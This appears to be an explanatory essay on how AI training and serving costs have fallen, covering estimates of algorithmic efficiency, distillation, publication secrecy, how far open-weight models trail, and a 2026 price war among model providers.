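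Copying an efficient design did not guarantee a good model. Meta claimed that Maverick matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters, but The Decoder reported that early versions of Llama 4 had done badly on reasoning tests. Meta then delayed Behemoth, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sherwood News, which contrasted the delay with the success of much smaller and cheaper models, including DeepSeek's.

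### Why GPT-5 took less compute to train

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to support the idea that laboratories shifted from building larger models to improving efficiency after DeepSeek's low-cost releases. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

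Reasoning training explains most of the change. Until September 2024, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a model's pretraining cost $200 million and its post-training $2 million, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reinforcement learning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. It also estimates that these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would reduce the cost of the example run from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases this second estimate on limited data and warns that it varies between tests.

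OpenAI could in principle have built an even better model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires the model to write many answers, which is slower and more expensive with a bigger model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good training problems. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

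Hardware was another obstacle to a much larger run. Transformer calculates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed 10²⁷ operations to pretrain. At the rate DeepSeek and Meta achieved, that is about 830 million chip-hours, or $1.7 billion at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have taken nearly a year.

Epoch AI's explanation does not involve DeepSeek, and the dates support it. OpenAI introduced reasoning training with o1 four months before R1, so it did not need DeepSeek to show that the method worked. R1 did give every other laboratory a published method to follow, and it may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to release something quickly. But both companies were mostly taking advantage of the fact that post-training was still cheap.

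Laboratories could scale up post-training cheaply only for a short time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $200 million after eight months, and tripling it is then expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. It said this forecast could be wrong if laboratories ran short of pretraining text or good problems for reinforcement learning.

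### Routing and open weights

GPT-5 is a family of models with a router, software that decides which model handles each request. Most questions go to a quick general model, and harder ones go to a version that reasons at length. With o3-mini, users chose between low, medium and high reasoning effort themselves.

Routing saves compute in answering users, not in training. Suppose a quick answer uses one unit of compute and a long one uses ten. If the router sends 90 per cent of questions to the quick model, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 units, compared with 10 if every question got a long answer. The saving depends on how well the router sorts questions, because a hard question sent to the quick model may get a poor answer. Reasoning training made routing worthwhile because it led to long answers that use far more compute than short ones. DeepSeek's low prices gave OpenAI another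 reason to hold down the cost of serving users, but V3 and R1 were separate models, so OpenAI did not get the idea of a router from them.

DeepSeek's influence is easier to believe in the case of OpenAI's open-weight models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A few months earlier, The Decoder had named OpenAI alongside DeepSeek as showing renewed interest in open models. OpenAI had sold access to private models for years, but by 2025 customers could download good alternatives for free. The new models let OpenAI compete with DeepSeek for users who wanted to run their own models, while keeping GPT-5's parameters private preserved the advantage of its best model.

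### How OpenAI divided its research compute

GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI took from The Information. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

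The $5 billion for 2024 is based on two figures that OpenAI gave investors: $3 billion for compute to train models, and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Its estimate of about $500 million for final runs is 10 per cent of the total. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share 7 per cent. If it had not spread the cost at all, the share would be 12.5 per cent.

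GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost between $17 million and $83 million at $2 per chip-hour and the computing speed per chip that DeepSeek and Meta achieved. It puts the reasoning training behind o1 and related models at 1 to 30 per cent of the underlying model's compute. Even at the top of both ranges, the reasoning training for a model built on GPT-4o would have cost about $25 million.

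The other 90 per cent went to experiments and other research. This split predates R1, so it can't have been a response to DeepSeek. It also explains how OpenAI could spend more while training a smaller model. The new methods were cheap to apply once OpenAI knew how to use them, but learning how took a lot of testing. If a rival's low-cost release persuades a laboratory to look harder for efficiency, the laboratory's spending may rise at first.

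Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's total spending on compute was still growing a year later, with about $50 billion planned for 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

### Meta's claim about Muse Spark

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, after nine months of rebuilding its pretraining methods, the company can reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

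Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a curve relating compute to performance. It then compared how many operations the old and new methods needed to reach a given level of performance. This is a standard way to measure a compute multiplier, and because it counts operations, better chips cannot inflate the result. But a gain in small runs can grow or shrink in large ones. The figure also covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or the nine months of experiments.

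A tenfold gain is also surprisingly large for the one year between the releases of Maverick and Muse Spark. Barnett had estimated the usual rate of improvement in pretraining at about threefold a year. Meta may have made exceptional progress, or Maverick may have been inefficient to start with. The second explanation is plausible given Llama 4's troubles, and it would mean that much of the gain came from catching up with methods that other laboratories already used. Meta claims that Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", but competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not make their base models available.

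Outsiders cannot measure DeepSeek's part in this because Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta's motive for starting over is clearer. Siegler described the company offering individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to help restart its AI work after Llama fell behind. DeepSeek was among the companies that had overtaken Meta.

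Meta also worked on reducing the cost of answering users. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for long reasoning. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and loses 0.05 for every thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer scores 0.5 and a 4,000-token answer scores 0.8, so the model learns to use fewer tokens when it can. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by writing more again. The penalty addresses R1's tendency to reason too long about simple questions.

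Outside tests suggest Muse Spark was a strong model with gaps. It ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index at release. On a test of office work by AI agents, it scored 1,427, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,648 and GPT-5.4 with 1,676, The Decoder reported. These results support Meta's claim to have caught up in quality, but they do not show how much compute the model used.

Meta plans to use its savings to train larger models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each model tests the methods before Meta trains a larger one. Larger models were already in development. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that companies would use their savings this way.

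### Keeping methods secret

Muse Spark was also Meta's first frontier model without open weights. Meta had studied DeepSeek's published methods in 2025, but a year later it kept its own methods private. In the example of the two labs, Meta went from adopting a smaller lab's discovery to trying to keep a 50 to 1 lead.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish research there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, reports that the delays applied to generative AI papers that DeepMind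 considered strategic.

Researchers said that DeepMind had also withheld work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This research would not have helped a competitor build anything, so Google seems to have wanted to protect its reputation and avoid quarrels with rivals as well as protect its lead.

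OpenAI is a more likely cause of DeepMind's new publication rules than DeepSeek. Google researchers invented and published the Transformer, and OpenAI profited by building its GPT models on it. The Next Web names both OpenAI and DeepSeek as competitors that put DeepMind under pressure. The story came out about ten weeks after R1, and the scientists described a change that had already happened, so DeepSeek may have strengthened the policy without starting it.

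Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the change "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". Her company stands to lose from it because small developers depend heavily on published research. Lab B also stands to lose, because it has too little compute to test many ideas itself.

A six-month delay helps a lab only until someone else finds the method. In the example, Lab A keeps its 50 to 1 lead for the full six months if Lab B has no other way to learn the method. If B works it out in four months, the last two months of secrecy gain A nothing. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed DeepSeek by only about four months. Secrecy works better for details that a finished model doesn't reveal, such as how to keep thousands of chips busy, than for the fact that a new kind of training works.

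Tighter rules did not keep Google reliably ahead either. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed rivals in late 2025 and alarmed OpenAI. But Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026, Google's models trailed the best American models at coding and general intelligence, and that some open Chinese models had passed them too. Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but missed that date and another in mid-July.

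## How fast costs fall, and who finds the savings first

A frontier laboratory can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals can afford to train a model that matches it. How long that takes depends mainly on how fast the compute needed to train such a model falls. Recent estimates of this rate range from about 3x to about 60x a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

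Catch-up efficiency is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier efficiency is how much more capability better methods give the leading laboratories for a given amount of compute. Catch-up efficiency is easier to measure, because anyone with the data can list the models that reach a given score and track how the smallest training run among them shrinks over time. Measuring frontier efficiency requires knowing how good this year's largest run would have been with last year's methods. Researchers usually estimate this by training small models with old and new methods and extending the trend, as Meta did for Muse Spark.

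A low-cost release is usually evidence that a developer is catching up. DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on sale for months, and R1 roughly matched o1. Followers can use the shortcuts that Denain and Wu listed, such as training on a stronger model's answers, so we can't infer from DeepSeek's low costs how much compute OpenAI would have needed for the model after o1. A low-cost model that beat everything else on the market would be much better evidence of efficiency at the frontier.

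The rate makes a large difference to followers. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on the training run that first reaches some capability, and chip prices stay the same:

| Yearly fall in compute | Cost one year later | Cost two years later | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $33 million | $11 million | 25 months |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million | 15 months |
| 16x | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 10 months |
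| 30x | $3.3 million | $110,000 | 8 months |
| 60x | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 7 months |

If costs fall 3x a year, a company with $10 million has to wait about two years to afford the training run. At 30x a year, it waits eight months, and a university could afford the run in the second year.

### What the estimates measured

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Its statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now calls that assumption clearly false and agrees with the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the study's 95 per cent range runs from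 1.5x to 64x.

The 2024 study also stopped before reasoning models appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and put them all on one scale. This avoids a common problem, which is that models soon score close to 100 per cent on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, giving GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

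C = k × log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training run, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k).

To find k, they needed models that differed only in compute, so they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to one recipe in several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

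| Family | k | Fall in compute per year | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

If extra compute adds little capability, better methods have to explain more of the observed progress, so a low k produces a high estimate. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least but could not find a reason to exclude it. As a check, they looked for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute. The rates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. This method can give badly wrong rates. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year, but OpenAI plainly did not discover a fivefold saving in that month, and the gap arose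 because xAI had used far more compute.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x on an average that gave more weight to the more reliable lines. The overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 200x.

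Some of those lines rest on two or three models, and one fell 30,000x a year. A critic suggested that wasteful early models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated the result. Removing those two lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x, so they were not the main cause. The analysis also tested reasoning models at their highest effort, where they write long answers, so part of the apparent saving in training is a cost that moves to inference.

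The choice of models may explain as much of the disagreement as the statistics do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and tracks the smallest training run that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. That run shrank 50-fold among ten major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If each fall took the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, to the end of the data, the rates are about 6x and 63x a year, so one dataset can produce a rate close to either of the 2025 estimates.

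Efficiency mattered much less for the best models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the amount of compute accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of their period. Between those two models, the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry were worth a factor of 7.5.

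Ho's best guess, after reviewing all these studies except the last, is about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate of efficiency progress to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development without extra compute, and found that published figures still differed by an order of magnitude. For matching an existing model, I would put more weight on 6x to 20x than on either extreme, because the 3x estimate leaves out post-training and the 60x estimate depends on a few unusual models.

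### How much of the progress is efficiency

If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs are not that different. He thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers now filter their training text, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to write more. The data supplier Surge AI was earning more than $1 billion a year by August 2025.

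*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core training method have saved less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models, but the argument is easy to check against an example. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay offers a rough split of that 600-fold fall:

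| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better training methods | 5x |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

The factors are guesses, which the author picked so that they multiply to 600. If they are about right, improvements other than hardware cut costs 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

According to the essay, some estimates may also count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' peak speed, then buys a larger cluster and drops to 40 per cent because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. After months of work, its engineers get back to 60 per cent. The company may record a 1.5x efficiency gain, but an outsider who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips will overstate its progress. Amodei's figure of 4x a year probably includes gains of this kind, according to the essay, though only Anthropic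 could confirm that.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for data and mixture of experts. Most of the rest appeared only when they extended their results to larger runs, because the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. They estimated that advantage at 77x for 2017 training budgets and 352x for 2023 budgets, the latter for a Transformer trained to the 2020 scaling rules. Multiplying the 352x by 3.7x for Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text and 2.6x for everything else gives about 3,400x in total.

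On this account, a laboratory that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would seem to become more efficient every year. The result extrapolates from experiments several orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs of 2023, and small changes in the fitted curves alter the total. But it is consistent with how the Transformer replaced the LSTM almost everywhere as budgets grew.

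These objections cast more doubt on fast efficiency gains at the frontier than on fast catch-up. A company trying to match last year's model saves money whether it uses a better algorithm or trains on another model's answers. As Barnett argued, distillation mostly helps followers, because the leading laboratory has no stronger model to learn from.

### Do the big advances need big computers?

If the largest savings appear only in large training runs, the richest laboratories should find them first. At the University of Chicago, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested this idea in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until the run is large.

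They first estimated past gains from published results. In translation tests from 2017, the best earlier model needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to match a Transformer that used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20x. A larger Transformer gained about 50x. They estimated a gain of 7x to 11x from mixture of experts, and classed both it and the Transformer as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent changes, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range) and rotary position encoding (which represents word order), gave gains of about 1.7x each.

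They then trained copies of a small GPT-2-style model, changing one feature at a time, at two sizes. The gain is the number of training steps the unchanged model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model needed:

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
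| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares stored data to save memory. Both hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

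The experiments provide weak support for the main claim. Neither compute-dependent change beat the unchanged model on this measure, and the two model sizes differ by only about a factor of two. The team could not afford to test mixture of experts and did not compare the Transformer with an older design, so its evidence on the largest advances comes entirely from other papers. The supposedly compute-independent gains almost halved in the larger model. The results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unchanged larger model (3.418 against 3.542), which by the study's definition should mean a gain above 1. The 11x figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways, and Gundlach's group credits the technique with only 2x.

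The study also classifies advances by where they produce gains, which may not be where they were first conceived. At the computing speed per chip that DeepSeek and Meta achieved, the smaller Transformer run of 2017 would now take about three chip-hours and cost around $6. Developing the idea took many more runs, but it did not require a modern frontier budget.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago team, responds to the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson notes that progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips at a leading laboratory, more than most independent researchers can use. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look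 good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A company without mid-sized clusters can therefore be unable to tell which of its ideas will work at large scale.

### Did chip shortages make DeepSeek more inventive?

DeepSeek seems to be the obvious counterexample, since it had weaker chips than its American rivals and trained V3 with a fraction of Llama's compute. Its chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. Limited access to those chips clearly shaped some of V3, particularly the software that worked around the H800's slow connections, and American labs with faster connections had less reason to write such software.

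Scarcity explains less about other parts of V3. Other researchers had tested mixture-of-experts designs, which save between 2x and 11x depending on the estimate, years before V3 used one. Josephson points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips for two months to benefit from them, and it had thousands more for experiments. It was short of compute only compared with Meta and a few others.

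Across their 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that all ten major developers got more performance from each unit of compute than small developers did. This suggests that scarce compute does not reliably make developers more efficient. DeepSeek's advantage over the small developers was 2.3x, while Microsoft's was about 60x. Microsoft's compact Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic data, probably explain much of its lead. Developers who concentrate on smaller models appeared to be more efficient, but the result was not statistically significant.

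Efficiency also varies widely around these averages. Even among the ten major developers, after allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. A single impressive release is therefore poor evidence that a company is more efficient in general. Most plausibly, scarcity influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for, and its staff, software and thousands of chips allowed it to find them.

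### Copying the leader's answers

A follower can avoid some of the search by distilling the leader's model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but did not publish it. DeepSeek has acknowledged only accidental use, through answers from OpenAI's models in its web data. Both companies could be partly right, and outsiders cannot settle the question without OpenAI's account records or DeepSeek's training data.

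Anthropic claims that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, about 16 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the third stage of training R1. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the 26 billion tokens would cost $390,000 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output price of $15 per million. That would have been a tiny part of MiniMax's research budget. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of the text went into training or how much it improved MiniMax's models.

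Distillation also distorts measurements of efficiency, because estimates of training compute normally count only the student's run. If a teacher cost $100 million to train and a student reaches nearly the same score for $3 million, the student looks like a 33-fold improvement, although nobody could have trained it without the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason, while MIRI kept them in because followers do learn from existing models. Including them changed Ho and colleagues' estimate only slightly, from 6x to 5x a year, but their list of distilled models is probably incomplete because developers often don't disclose distillation.

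Laboratories have responded by sharing less. OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's reasoning, not the full text. A student model that sees only a question and a final answer has to work out the steps itself, whereas R1's published reasoning gives it a full worked example. Companies can also close accounts, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. These limits don't affect answers that users have already posted online, which is where Vicuna's developers got their ChatGPT conversations in 2023. Hiding the reasoning also makes a model less useful to honest customers who want to check how it reached an answer.

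Distillation alone is unlikely to explain how quickly followers catch up. Ho thinks it helped DeepSeek get close to o1, but says the short gap is already less surprising when costs fall severalfold each year. He also cites Nathan Lambert's argument that Chinese laboratories have not relied on distillation alone.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The four-month gap between o1 and R1 was not unusual. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Competing frontier labs are not much closer to each other. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units on their scale. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was roughly four months behind the first.

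These are gaps in test scores, and developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at real work, so customers may experience a longer lag.

The lag also depends on how much compute the follower has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. Let g be the yearly catch-up rate, and suppose the follower always has 1/r of the leader's compute. For each year that the follower trails, the model it has to match took a fifth as much compute as the leader uses now, and matching it has become g times cheaper. The lag in years is then

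lag = log r ÷ log(5 × g)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about ten months if g is 3, and by five or six months if g is 30. To trail by only three months, it would need half the leader's compute if g is 3, and between a quarter and a third if g is 30. The short lag of open-weight models therefore suggests that their developers are catching up quickly, that they use more compute than people assume, or that the leaders have not put all their compute into the largest possible runs. GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, is an example of the last possibility.

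The formula applies only if the follower's compute also grows 5x a year. A follower with a fixed budget would make only about five months of frontier progress each year if g is 3, and about eight months if g is 30. Its models would improve, but it would fall further behind every year.

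## The 2026 price war and how models became cheaper to run

Because followers caught up within months, customers in 2026 could usually find a cheaper model nearly as capable as the one they used. AI agents gave many of them a new reason to look. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one job, so a company that adopted agents could see its bill rise even as the price per token fell.

### Complaints about AI bills

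By early summer these bills had become a problem for the companies selling the models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's claim that an unnamed client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A Bain survey is better evidence of the general mood. Of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that corporate concern over cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

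### Chinese cuts in May and June

DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. In late May, DeepSeek and the phone and car maker Xiaomi both cut their prices. Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 per cent, and Jiang (2026) reports in *AI for less* that this cut triggered others.

In June Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70 per cent and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models. Alibaba took 50 per cent off Qwen3.7-Max for the annual 18 June shopping festival. ByteDance launched a smaller version of its video generator, Seedance 2.0, at 23 yuan ($3.40) per million tokens, half the price of the standard version. Analysts at Bank of America Securities saw limited differences in capability between the main Chinese models, which leaves price as an obvious way to compete.

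### OpenAI and Anthropic from June to November

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, a data scientist's blog post (Woolf, 2026), lists most of the American price cuts by date. The table adds the October and November releases. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and "cached input" is text that the company has already processed and stored.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
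|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month price | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
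| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |

By 21 July the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch was describing a token price war started by Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, still called xAI by other outlets). The headline of its article, *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に* (2026), raised the possibility that the cheaper models were really expensive. Nine days later OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, five weeks after launching it. With the announcement, OpenAI published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf points out that at its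 old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so OpenAI seems to have had DeepSeek in mind, at least when it drew the chart.

The price war was busiest in late September 2026. On Monday the 21st, xAI released Grok 4.7 and advertised how much performance it gave for the money. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Mills (2026) wrote in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that much of Grok's price advantage had gone within 24 hours. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash earlier in the month.

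Woolf thinks it reasonable to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other. Two companies that announce models on the same day can hardly have designed them in response to each other, but prices are easier to change at short notice. Anthropic cut its charge for cached text to 5 per cent of the input price with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI matched that rate a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol. On 7 October Anthropic halved the cached price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*), which made all three of its prices the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's. Haiku 5.5 came out the same day at the same price as GPT-6 Luna.

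Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek cut its prices in October. PYMNTS reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut prices after Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released open models for businesses. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that DeepSeek kept its prices unchanged when it upgraded V4.1 Flash on 17 October. PYMNTS also said the updates finish tasks faster and for less money, so both reports may be right if the upgraded model uses fewer tokens for the same task.

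In November Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which was 20 per cent cheaper and 30 per cent faster, according to Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents, at roughly half the cost per task, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*.

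### Sparse attention

In the attention step, an ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one. Doubling a document's length therefore doubles the attention work for each new token and roughly quadruples it for the whole document. The latent attention in DeepSeek's V3 shrinks the data stored for each earlier token, but the model still uses all of them.

Sparse attention makes the model consult only some of them. DeepSeek introduced its version with an experimental release of V3.2 in September 2025 and used sparse attention again in V4. In V3.2 the process has three steps for each new token:

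1. A small scoring network, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, rates how relevant each earlier token is. It uses few numbers per token and low precision, so each rating is cheap.
2. The software keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest ratings.
3. The full attention step runs on those tokens alone.

With 128,000 tokens of earlier text, the expensive step handles about 1/62 of the tokens it otherwise would. The total saving in computation is smaller because the scoring network still processes all 128,000. With fewer than 2,048 tokens of earlier text, there is no saving because no tokens are left out. Sparse attention is therefore most useful for long documents and for agents that build up a long history.

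When DeepSeek released V3.2, it cut its prices by more than half and reported that the model performed about as well as the previous version. V3.2's sparse attention can still miss a passage that matters if its scoring network rates that passage too low. But the model selects which tokens to keep, while simpler versions of sparse attention follow a fixed pattern.

### Caching repeated input

An agent's model has no memory between calls, so at each step the agent sends it the instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has done so far, with a little new material at the end. If the text begins the same way as last time, the provider can reuse the key-value data it has already computed for that part. The provider charges slightly more than usual to store the data (a cache write) and much less than usual each time it reuses the data (a cache read).

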